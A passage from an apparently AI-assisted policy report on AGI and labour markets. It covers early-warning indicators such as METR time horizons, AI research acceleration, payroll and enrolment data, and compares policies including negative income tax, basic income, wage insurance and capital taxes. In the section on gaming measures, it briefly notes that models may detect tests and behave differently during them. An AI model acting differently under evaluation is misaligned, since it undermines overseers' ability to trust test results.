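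A second signal of the same quality would raise the probability from 57 to 91 per cent, high enough to justify even closing the courses, but only if the two signals' errors are independent. Layoffs and graduate hiring do not meet this condition, because an ordinary recession affects both.

The same arithmetic explains how people can act together without sharing a forecast. Here are three ministers who start with different beliefs about displacement.

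| | Before any reading | After a signal | After no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sceptical minister** | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| **Middling minister** | 14% | 57% | 3% |
| **Worried minister** | 30% | 77% | 9% |

Before checking the indicator, only the worried minister would hire the extra staff. All three would hire them if it gave a signal, and none would if it didn't. They still disagree about the accountancy courses. They also have to agree roughly on how accurate the indicator is. This is the hardest part, because Sahm could check her rule against half a century of recessions, but nobody has seen an economy with AGI.

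### Who holds the figures

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How late it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Testing groups such as METR | At least a week or two after testing begins, often much longer | Messy work, and models nobody has let them test |
| Share of AI research automated | AI companies | When the company chooses | Whether the automated part is the part that matters |
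| Use of AI | AI companies | Months, at the company's discretion | Rivals' customers, and anyone who lost a job |
| Hiring and pay | Statistical agencies and payroll firms | About a month for surveys, half a year for fuller counts | The cause |
| Layoffs | Employers | At once, if announced | People whom nobody hired in the first place |
| Labour's share of income | Statistical agencies | A month or more after each quarter, then revised | The cause |
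| Enrolment | Colleges | Weeks after term begins | Jobs themselves, since students act on expectations |

The indicators near the top of the table should move first, but they say least about whether anyone has been harmed.

### The length of a task

METR's measure of task length, which rose from minutes to hours between 2024 and 2026, is the best-known indicator of what models can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

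$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon" is $h$, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 16 hours and an invented $k$ of 1, the agent would succeed at four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours. METR warned at the same time that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

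Statisticians have found other problems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that errors in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which models cross a given line by about five months. That difference matters a lot for a security measure but hardly at all for a five-year reform of unemployment insurance.

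The bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. They are self-contained and a computer can usually mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

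METR has since tried to fix this with a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. One task was to design a new test for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Task length therefore looks like a reasonable trigger for preparing against automated hacking, where success is easy to check, but a poor one for deciding how many social workers to train.

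### How much of AI research AI does

If AI speeds up AI research, every other indicator could start moving faster. Sarma and colleagues call this speedup the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. A few companies hold almost all the data on it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Fortune, 2026) described this as agents doing three days' work for every day of human work. But the figure measures running time, and an agent can run all day without making progress. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents still did very little high-level planning.

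Outsiders have had one close look at a frontier AI company, when METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Including other developers' models lowered the speed-up estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

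That estimate bears directly on a trigger in Anthropic's safety policy, which defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where the increase is plausibly due to AI. The company stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it.

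An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with a true value above or below the threshold. A better-written trigger would have specified in advance what to do in that case, for instance by requiring action once the chance of being above the threshold reached one in three.

### What usage data add

AI companies know which tasks people bring to their models. The best-known public source of this information is the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by the tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations. It also separates people who hand over a whole task from those who work through it with the model. In the September 2025 edition, businesses handed over the whole task in 77 per cent of their use of Anthropic's developer interface, compared with about half of use on its chat site. A rise in that share for bookkeeping, for example, would be an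 early hint that firms no longer wanted a person involved.

To protect privacy, the index leaves out tasks with very few conversations or users. The January 2026 edition covered only 17.2 per cent of the tasks in the catalogue (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*). To estimate how much time current models could save, Wan and colleagues had a language model play a worker doing each task with a chatbot. By this estimate, workers in 47 per cent of US occupations could save substantial time on at least half their tasks, but people made little use of Claude for 79 per cent of the tasks with large predicted savings. Because the workers were simulated, these estimates are suggestive at best. If they are even roughly right, though, a lot of displacement could happen without any improvement in the models, and an indicator that tracked only capability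 would miss it.

Averages also hide the firms that are moving fastest. OpenAI found that the top tenth of its business customers generated 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical firms in mid-2026, up from 2.6 times in January. An early warning would probably come from these firms. Linking their AI usage records to payrolls, as the SCSP–NVIDIA task force proposed, would show whether job losses follow heavy use.

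### Young workers and everyone else

The evidence of harm is strongest for people at the start of their careers. The 13 per cent relative fall in young people's employment, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, America's largest payroll company, and compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI with other workers at the same firms. Because they compared workers within firms, a bad year at one company cannot explain the result. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of the youngest software developers fell by nearly 20 per cent from its late-2022 peak.

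Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger reached a similar conclusion with different data. They studied the online profiles and job adverts of 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to bring AI into its operations. Within about six quarters, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 8 per cent relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than sacking more.

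Other careful studies found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2 per cent. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that Americans moved between kinds of work only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than when computers and the internet arrived. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists reported no systematic rise in unemployment in the jobs where people use AI most, but they found tentative signs of slower hiring of young people.

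These findings conflict less than they seem to. If 22- to 25-year-olds are 8 per cent of the workers in an occupation and their employment falls by 13 per cent, total employment falls by about 1 per cent, which is too small for most surveys to detect. The Danish study also followed people who already had jobs, so it left out those whom firms had decided not to hire.

The cause is less clear, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after leaving out technology firms, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. Most of these studies also stop in 2025, before agents took over as much coding as described earlier, so the studies may well understate what is happening now.

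Pay has changed less than hiring so far, contrary to the expectation that wages fall first. Announced layoffs suggest that AI has had a small effect. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers blamed on AI, out of 1.2 million in total. That count could be too high or too low, because a firm may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor, or may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

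Labour's share of income in American business fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the share has been falling since about 2000, so its level is not a striking sign of AGI and is almost useless as a trigger for action. A sudden change in its rate of decline might be of some use.

### Fewer students in computing

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent. The data come from a panel of colleges that report every year. Final figures are due in January, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment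 Trends* (2026).

AI is a plausible reason, but the graduate figure is weak evidence for it. New full-time enrolment fell by about 10 per cent across American graduate programmes in science, engineering and health between 2024 and 2025 (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*), and AI is unlikely to have put people off health fields such as nursing. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) points to costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students, as well as uncertainty about AI. Many graduate students in computing also come from abroad and need visas.

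The undergraduate figure is more informative because undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose by 0.6 per cent, so something put students off computing in particular. It could have been AI, several years of news about layoffs at technology companies, or the end of a long boom in the subject.

Even if AI was the cause of the fall in computing enrolment, enrolment measures what 18-year-olds and their parents believe about jobs four years from now. Those beliefs may come from the same alarming forecasts everyone else has read, in which case the fall does not independently confirm the forecasts. A student who avoids computing because of a false alarm has also made a choice that is hard to reverse.

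### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either happens, governments that have assumed AGI is far off should revise their plans.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether either trigger has been met. Measured by OpenAI's running times, agents put in 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76 per cent, well over half, but they make almost none of the decisions about what to research. For the other trigger, if "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, a 17-hour horizon in May 2026 that doubled every four months would reach that length in early 2027. On the messier tasks that OpenAI's and Google's staff actually hand over, it could take years longer. Anyone adopting these triggers would first have to specify the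 kind of project, the success rate and the measure of research.

Sarma and colleagues also want much more frequent monitoring. They argue that if AGI could arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will come too late. A yearly figure for something that doubles every four months can be too low by a factor of eight before the next one appears. They think forecasters should work more like financial analysts, who update several models constantly as new figures arrive. The measures they would track include reasoning on unfamiliar problems, spending on computing power, effects on productivity, and skills that matter for national security.

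Frequent readings also produce more false alarms. An indicator with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, read once a year, gives a false alarm about once a decade. If it is read monthly, with the same rate each time and independent errors, it gives at least one false alarm in 72 per cent of years. Requiring two signals in a row cuts that to about 10 per cent, but it delays the response by a month and misses some real cases. That seems worthwhile for job losses, but not for a model that can help make a weapon.

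Sarma and colleagues propose triggers but warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to choose in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. Their argument is persuasive for actions that are hard to undo. For cheap, reversible ones, such as hiring benefits staff for a year, an automatic start is probably better, because a reassessment can easily take longer than the action would.

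### People will game the measures

Once money or regulation depends on a number, the people it affects have a reason to change the number or its definition. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons was originally a model that could "significantly help" certain groups. According to Bello, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met a very literal reading of this wording, though it believed the model did not pose the risk the threshold was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. That may have been an honest correction of loose wording, but to outsiders it looks the same as weakening the threshold because a model had met it.

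Governments have their own reasons to dislike some statistics. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the agency released weak jobs figures.

Models can also distort results, because they can increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. Private test questions help, as do tests that change every month. Combining measures held by different organisations helps more, because an AI company could train a model to do badly on a test but could not easily alter ADP's payroll data or a college's enrolment figures as well. A published rule that the old definition stays in use alongside any new one for a year would also make it harder to change definitions unnoticed.

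### Labour data arrive late

Lee (2026), in *Position*, complains that official labour statistics appear long after the event, contain little detail about tasks and rely on surveys that fewer people answer. The response rate for America's main household survey fell from nearly 90 per cent in the early 2010s to under 70 per cent in 2025. A government shutdown that autumn left the country with no official unemployment rate for October. Later counts cut the original estimate of jobs in March 2025 by nearly 900,000.

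A two-month delay in the data matters little for measures that take five years to prepare. It matters more for payments that a government can start within weeks, and faster data exist for those. Weekly counts of new unemployment insurance claims arrive within days, and ADP began publishing weekly job estimates in late 2025. But a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim, and freelance translators are not on a payroll, so these figures would miss two of the groups most likely to be hit first. A quarterly survey of recent graduates would be a cheap way to find some of the people they miss.

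### The best models are out of sight

METR's public measurements cover only public models. The models that would speed up research are the stronger ones that companies use internally for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that progress was steady apart from a single jump in 2026. The acceleration at Anthropic became clear only when METR added internal models to the chart.

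Outsiders also cannot rely entirely on what companies publish. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR used numbers in that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public statement was defensible, but anyone planning to act when the pace doubled would have wanted to know how close it was.

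Access for independent evaluators is the obvious remedy, and METR's visit is evidence that it can work. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing information. Readers still had to take much of the evidence on trust. Legal reporting duties would go further, and OpenAI supports requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards automated research. But in 2025 the United States revoked an order that required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and China's rules exempt unreleased systems.

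A hidden model may still have visible effects. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* suggests watching cybersecurity, where new abilities may appear sooner than in benchmarks. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a sign of this kind, though the harm had already begun by then.

### Reaching a trigger and doing nothing

Politicians can ignore a trigger even when nobody disputes the measurement. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and that no single one changed policy much. Most of those milestones had no planned response attached, so they are a poor test of whether triggers work. But a minister facing an election may not want to announce that mass displacement has probably begun, especially when the signal has a 43 per cent chance of being wrong.

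Legislators can write the cheapest responses into law, such as benefits that rise automatically. For the rest, they can require officials to explain their decisions. In Britain, when inflation is more than one percentage point away from its 2 per cent target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Legislators could similarly require a labour minister to write to parliament within 30 days of a trigger, naming the prepared measures she would start or explaining why she would start none. The letters did not stop British inflation from passing 11 per cent in 2022, but it was clear who had to answer for it.

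## Economic policies that hold up in different futures

A labour minister who has 30 days to name prepared measures must already have some ready, and many take years to build. She would have to start on those before any indicator gave a signal, while her colleagues still disagreed about how likely mass displacement was. Policies can be compared without settling that disagreement.

### The smallest regret

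*Regret* is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. If $V(a,s)$ is the value of policy $a$ in future $s$, then

$$\text{regret}(a,s) = \max_b V(b,s) - V(a,s)$$

where the maximum is over all the policies on offer. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that uses this quantity: find each policy's largest regret in any future, then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

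The figures below are invented and compare policies across three futures. In the mild future, a few per cent of workers lose their jobs and most of them find others. In the severe one, a fifth of jobs disappear within a decade. In the near-total one, hardly anyone can earn a living. Each figure is a policy's value compared with doing nothing, in billions of pounds a year, with the regret in brackets.

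| | Mild | Severe | Near-total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retraining** | 20 (0) | 15 (10) | 0 (80) | 80 |
| **Negative income tax** | 5 (15) | 25 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 |
| **Public ownership of many companies** | −25 (45) | 10 (15) | 80 (0) | 45 |

If displacement is mild, retraining is worth £20 billion a year. A government that bought companies instead would lose £25 billion, so its regret, the shortfall from the best policy, would be £45 billion. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, is the best policy in only one future, but it is never more than £30 billion behind the best policy in the others, which is why the rule selects it.

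Ministers can choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest without agreeing on probabilities, but they still have to agree on which futures to consider. If they rule out near-total displacement, the largest regret is 10 for retraining, 15 for the negative income tax and 45 for public ownership, so they should choose retraining. If they rule out mild displacement instead, the figures are 80, 30 and 15, and they should choose public ownership.

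Whether a policy looks robust depends on which futures a study includes. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four futures for the US budget without assigning them probabilities, and concludes that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. In the harshest of the four, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, labour force participation falls by 4, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Millions of people would lose out even though the economy grew faster, but most workers would still have jobs. A policy could therefore do well in all four futures and still fail if AGI replaced most workers.

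The rule also takes no account of how likely each future is. A minister who puts the chances at 80 per cent for the mild future, 15 per cent for the severe one and 5 per cent for the near-total one would expect retraining to be worth about £18 billion a year and the negative income tax about £10 billion. If her colleagues roughly share those beliefs, they should choose retraining rather than follow the rule.

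A stranger weakness is that adding a bad option can change the winner. Suppose someone proposes nationalising every data centre, which would be worth £130 billion a year in the near-total future but would lose £100 billion in the mild one and £40 billion in the severe one. Its largest regret is £120 billion, so it loses under the rule. But it also raises the best result in the near-total future, against which the other options are measured. The largest regret becomes £80 billion for the negative income tax and £50 billion for public ownership, so public ownership wins. An official drafting the list of options could exploit this, so it is worth rerunning the table with a few options left out.

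### Google DeepMind's recommendation

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to 24 policies on work, welfare and taxation. It considers disruption ranging from mild, temporary job losses to a theoretical economy with no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. In an essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies on how far they protect people's agency and democratic power, how much they improve welfare and resilience, how feasible they are, and how durable they would be in different scenarios.

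Phasing improves on the approach in the table above, where a government picks one policy and keeps it. A real government could start with a modest income guarantee and raise it only if displacement got worse.

The paper's method deserves more caution than its conclusion. An automated system of several AI agents evaluated the policies, which makes it easy to compare 24 of them in many futures and allows another team to repeat the exercise with different assumptions. But agents built on similar models have learned from much the same books and articles, so their agreement is weak evidence. Economists have written admiringly about the negative income tax since Milton Friedman promoted it in 1962, and a language model might be repeating their praise. There are also no results from an economy without labour to check the scores against. A partial test would be to have the agents predict the results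 of trials before they are published.

Google would also have to pay some of the taxes that such a study compares. That is a reason to have people outside the industry choose the criteria and their weights, but not a reason to dismiss the recommendation.

### A translator and her partner

A negative income tax pays households whose income is below a certain level instead of taxing them. With a guarantee $G$, a withdrawal rate $t$ and earnings $E$, the payment is

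$$P = G - tE$$

and it stops when earnings reach $G/t$.

Suppose the guarantee is £16,000 per household and the withdrawal rate is 50 per cent, so payments stop when household income reaches £32,000. A translator earns £34,000 and her partner earns £12,000 from a part-time job. These figures are invented and leave out other taxes and benefits.

| What happens | Earnings | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
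| Both work as before | £46,000 | £0 | £46,000 |
| Competition from AI halves her rates | £29,000 | £1,500 | £30,500 |
| She loses all her translating work | £12,000 | £10,000 | £22,000 |
| She then finds a part-time job paying £10,000 | £22,000 | £5,000 | £27,000 |
| Neither of them can find work | £0 | £16,000 | £16,000 |

A negative income tax responds to lower pay as well as to lost jobs, which matters if wages fall before employment does. Unemployment insurance would give a freelancer nothing if her rates halved, and might give her nothing even if her work stopped. The tax office also doesn't need to know whether AI caused the loss of income. These features are probably the best argument for putting a negative income tax at the centre of a plan.

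The American earned income tax credit tops up low pay but gives nothing to people with no earnings, so it would fail if displacement became severe. Britain's Universal Credit would hold up better because it also supports people without work. It uses monthly payroll data and withdraws 55p for each extra pound of take-home pay. However, most jobless claimants have to look for work.

Lowering the withdrawal rate lets people keep more of what they earn but extends payments to households with higher incomes. At 25 per cent, the same guarantee would pay something to every household earning less than £64,000. A government that combines a generous guarantee with a low withdrawal rate will therefore face a large bill.

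Critics of a guaranteed income worry that people would stop working. The US government tested this in four experiments between 1968 and 1982. Philip Robins reviewed the results and found that husbands worked the equivalent of about two fewer full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers about three. These effects are modest, though they might be larger under a permanent scheme, because the families knew that the payments would end. Working less would also matter most if automation is mild and employers still want workers, since near-total automation would leave hardly any work for people to give up.

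A negative income tax has a more serious problem in the future where AGI displaces nearly all workers, because most countries rely heavily on taxes on pay. If few people earn anything, nearly every household qualifies for the full guaranteed payment, while much of the revenue to fund it disappears. The policy can cope with severe displacement only if the government has another source of revenue.

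### Where each policy fails

*Getting to all-of-the-above*, from the think tank Brookings, sorts policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Judging by the names, brakes slow automation (a tax on it, for example), steers direct it towards tools that help workers (subsidies for assistive tools), buffers protect people's incomes (unemployment insurance), and shifts change how the economy shares its output (public ownership of capital).

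| Policy | How it works | Cost | Speed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retraining** | Prepares people for jobs that employers need to fill | Thousands of pounds per person | Months to years | Severe and near-total, when vacancies run out |
| **Wage insurance** | Replaces part of the pay cut when someone takes a worse job | Low if people return to work sooner | Weeks, once the law exists | Near-total, when there is no new job to take |
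| **Unemployment insurance** | Replaces part of lost pay for a limited time | Rises with job losses | Weeks, if the computers cope | Severe, when people stay jobless after payments end |
| **Negative income tax** | Tops up low incomes | Depends on the guarantee and withdrawal rate | Years to set up, then automatic | Near-total, if taxes on pay fund it |
| **Basic income** | Pays everyone the same | Very high before extra taxes | Quick to pay, slow to fund | Mild, when most recipients have a job |
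| **Shared ownership** | Gives people or the state a share of profits | High, if it is to replace wages | Decades to build | Mild, if the government buys too much |
| **Taxes on capital or computing** | Collect money from the machines' owners | Some lost investment | A few years | Mild, if they discourage useful investment |

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can help workers today. This argument is convincing for policies that would help even if job losses are mild, such as better unemployment insurance. It is much weaker for expensive policies that would help only if most work disappears.

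The Brookings report *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts that AI will affect jobs unevenly, so it favours targeted, adaptive policies over sweeping ones. Targeting saves money, but someone has to decide who qualifies. Under America's Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, workers had to show that foreign trade had cost them their jobs before they could get retraining and extended benefits. Showing that AI was responsible would be much harder, since even economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about its effect on jobs. Targeting by need or occupation seems more practical than targeting by the cause of job loss.

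### Does retraining work?

The trade programme is the closest precedent for retraining people after a large economic shock, and two studies of it reached very different conclusions. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar jobless workers who had not taken part. Four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group.

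Some of the officials who decided on applications were more lenient than others, and groups of workers were assigned to them almost at random. Benjamin Hyman used this to compare otherwise similar people, which deals better with the possibility that people who choose retraining already have worse prospects. He found that approval raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. In the hardest-hit regions, approved workers were also more likely to change industry and to move somewhere with better opportunities. AGI could remove that option by affecting offices everywhere at the same time.

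The evidence is weaker for ordinary American job centres. A national experiment that began in 2011 randomly offered some jobseekers advice and also money for training. Over 30 months, access to the training money made little difference to earnings, while one-to-one help from staff did some good.

The best results come from sectoral programmes, which train people for occupations in which local employers are hiring. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four of them and found that earnings rose by more than a tenth, and in the most successful case by about a third. But these programmes screened applicants carefully, and most participants had been in low-paid work. Nobody knows whether they would help a 50-year-old accountant regain her old salary.

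Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of ideas from outside researchers, includes a proposal to pay American employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee. An advantage of this is that an employer must first want to take the person on. Another proposal would adapt the trade programme to automation, starting at about $700 million a year and growing with displacement. If the 10 million American job losses implied by the surveyed economists' answers came within ten years, the starting budget would provide a total of $700 for each lost job, which would cover only a small part of a course. The provision for growth is therefore the most important part of the plan.

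### Insurance for pay and for jobs

Wage insurance pays a worker only after she finds a new job. If the translator's salaried colleague moves from a job paying £34,000 to one paying £24,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays her £5,000 a year for a fixed period. This gives her a reason to take the new job sooner.

The American trade programme offered such insurance to workers aged 50 and over whose new jobs paid less than $50,000. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimated that extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the cost. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* also calls the evidence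 promising. This is some of the best evidence for any policy in this section, but the scheme depends on employers hiring. If AI kept pushing wages down, the payments would also end after two years while the translator's colleague was still earning less.

Unemployment insurance supports people who have not found a new job. If job losses are serious but not unprecedented, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends expanding this insurance first, along with support for particular sectors and help with basic needs. For unprecedented losses, it suggests basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity, but with less certainty. The economist Robert Litan, who has argued since the 1980s for insuring displaced workers' earnings, sets out a costed proposal for workers harmed by AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings.

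Insurance has to grow quickly when it is needed. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, when firms are cutting costs anyway. In 2020 the US Congress gave every unemployment claimant a flat extra $600 a week, partly because many states' computers could not calculate a supplement based on each person's past pay. Many people received more than they had earned in work. The flat payment was much better than nothing, but a system able to pay, say, 80 per cent of lost wages would have matched payments more closely to what each person had lost.

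### The bill for a basic income

A universal basic income of $12,000 a year for each of America's 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion, about three fifths of federal revenue in 2025. That figure overstates the burden, because someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no worse off. A basic income of £16,000 per household with a 50 per cent tax on earnings would leave the translator's household with the same income as the negative income tax in every row where it receives a payment. A basic income moves more money back and forth than a negative income tax, but its payments are never delayed by checks on earnings.

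In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use one economic model to survey these proposals. They point out that equal payments alone leave the gap in pounds between rich and poor unchanged, so the effect on inequality depends largely on which taxes pay for them. (The payments would still matter a great deal to someone with no income.) They also warn that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If average income grew by 10 per cent a year, a payment worth a fifth of it would be worth less than a twelfth ten years later. They would link the payment to income from capital.

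Growiec and colleagues report that, in trials, basic income has generally done limited harm to people's willingness to work. One of the largest American trials gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month, and the share who had or were looking for work was about 2 percentage points lower. A trial like this can't show what would happen to wages or prices if everyone got the money, and no country has made a basic income permanent.

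Faster economic growth from AI may pay for less of this than some people hope. In the most benign future that Dynan and colleagues consider, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than official projections, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 39 per cent of GDP than it would otherwise be, which cancels about half of the projected increase. But 30 of those 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensioners would fall behind workers, and defence and education would take a shrinking share of national income. If Congress kept spending in line with the economy, as it usually has for most programmes, much of the saving would disappear, even without the added expense of a basic income.

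### What to tax when fewer people earn a living

A tax on capital can discourage people from building it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish between the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum needed for someone to invest, and any return above that, which economists call rent. Taxing rent does not reduce investment, while taxing the normal return can stop worthwhile projects.

Suppose an investor will build a data centre only if it earns at least 8 per cent a year after tax. If it earns 20 per cent, the rent is the 12 points above that minimum. A tax of half the rent takes 6 points and leaves 14, so she still builds it. If the government instead taxes half of *all* returns, a data centre that earns 10 per cent is left with 5, so she doesn't build it. Tax offices find it hard to tell a lucky investment from a rent, especially when a company's main assets are software and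 patents.

Which tax lasts depends on what becomes scarce. Growiec and colleagues write output as

$$Y = F(K, G(H, \text{AI}))$$

where $K$ is physical capital, including chips and robots, $H$ is human mental work and $\text{AI}$ is software. Physical machines need instructions from either people or software. If some essential tasks still need people, human work remains scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. If software can do everything, physical capital becomes the scarce ingredient, and its share of income approaches 100 per cent. In neither case does the software keep a large share, because companies can copy it onto any suitable chip and it becomes plentiful.

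This result weakens the case for a token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, measured in small chunks of text called tokens that are often parts of words. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue that such a tax, collected when a company sells the service, could effectively mitigate the economic risks of AGI. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a general capital tax, because ownership of AI is so concentrated, but they expect it to eventually become the least effective of the taxes they survey.

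The model does not specify how much monopoly power AI companies have. If two companies controlled all the best models and charged high prices, software could keep a large share of income for much longer than the model implies. Revenue from a token tax could also grow while software's share of income shrank. If AI services fell from 5 to 1 per cent of an economy that grew tenfold, a tax at a constant rate would raise twice as much. Firms that download an open model and run it on their own computers may be a bigger problem for the tax, since they buy no tokens.

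A consumption tax, such as value-added tax, is a safer choice while people still do most of the spending. It doesn't depend on wages, and a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. It takes a larger share of poor households' incomes, but a negative income tax could offset this. Korinek and Lockwood expect a consumption tax to stop being enough if AI systems begin to use a large share of the economy's resources for their own purposes, because those resources would no longer go into things people buy. Governments would then have to tax computing hardware or other capital directly, even if this discouraged some investment.

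The automation tax that could free the ten firms from the layoff trap is a different kind of tax because it is meant to change what firms do. If it worked perfectly, none of them would automate and it would raise no money. A government that relied on the revenue to pay for benefits would soon have a reason to want more automation.

### Profits booked abroad

Capital moves more easily than workers do. A company that owns valuable software can shift profits to a tax haven without moving its operations, by selling the software to a subsidiary there and then paying the subsidiary to use it.

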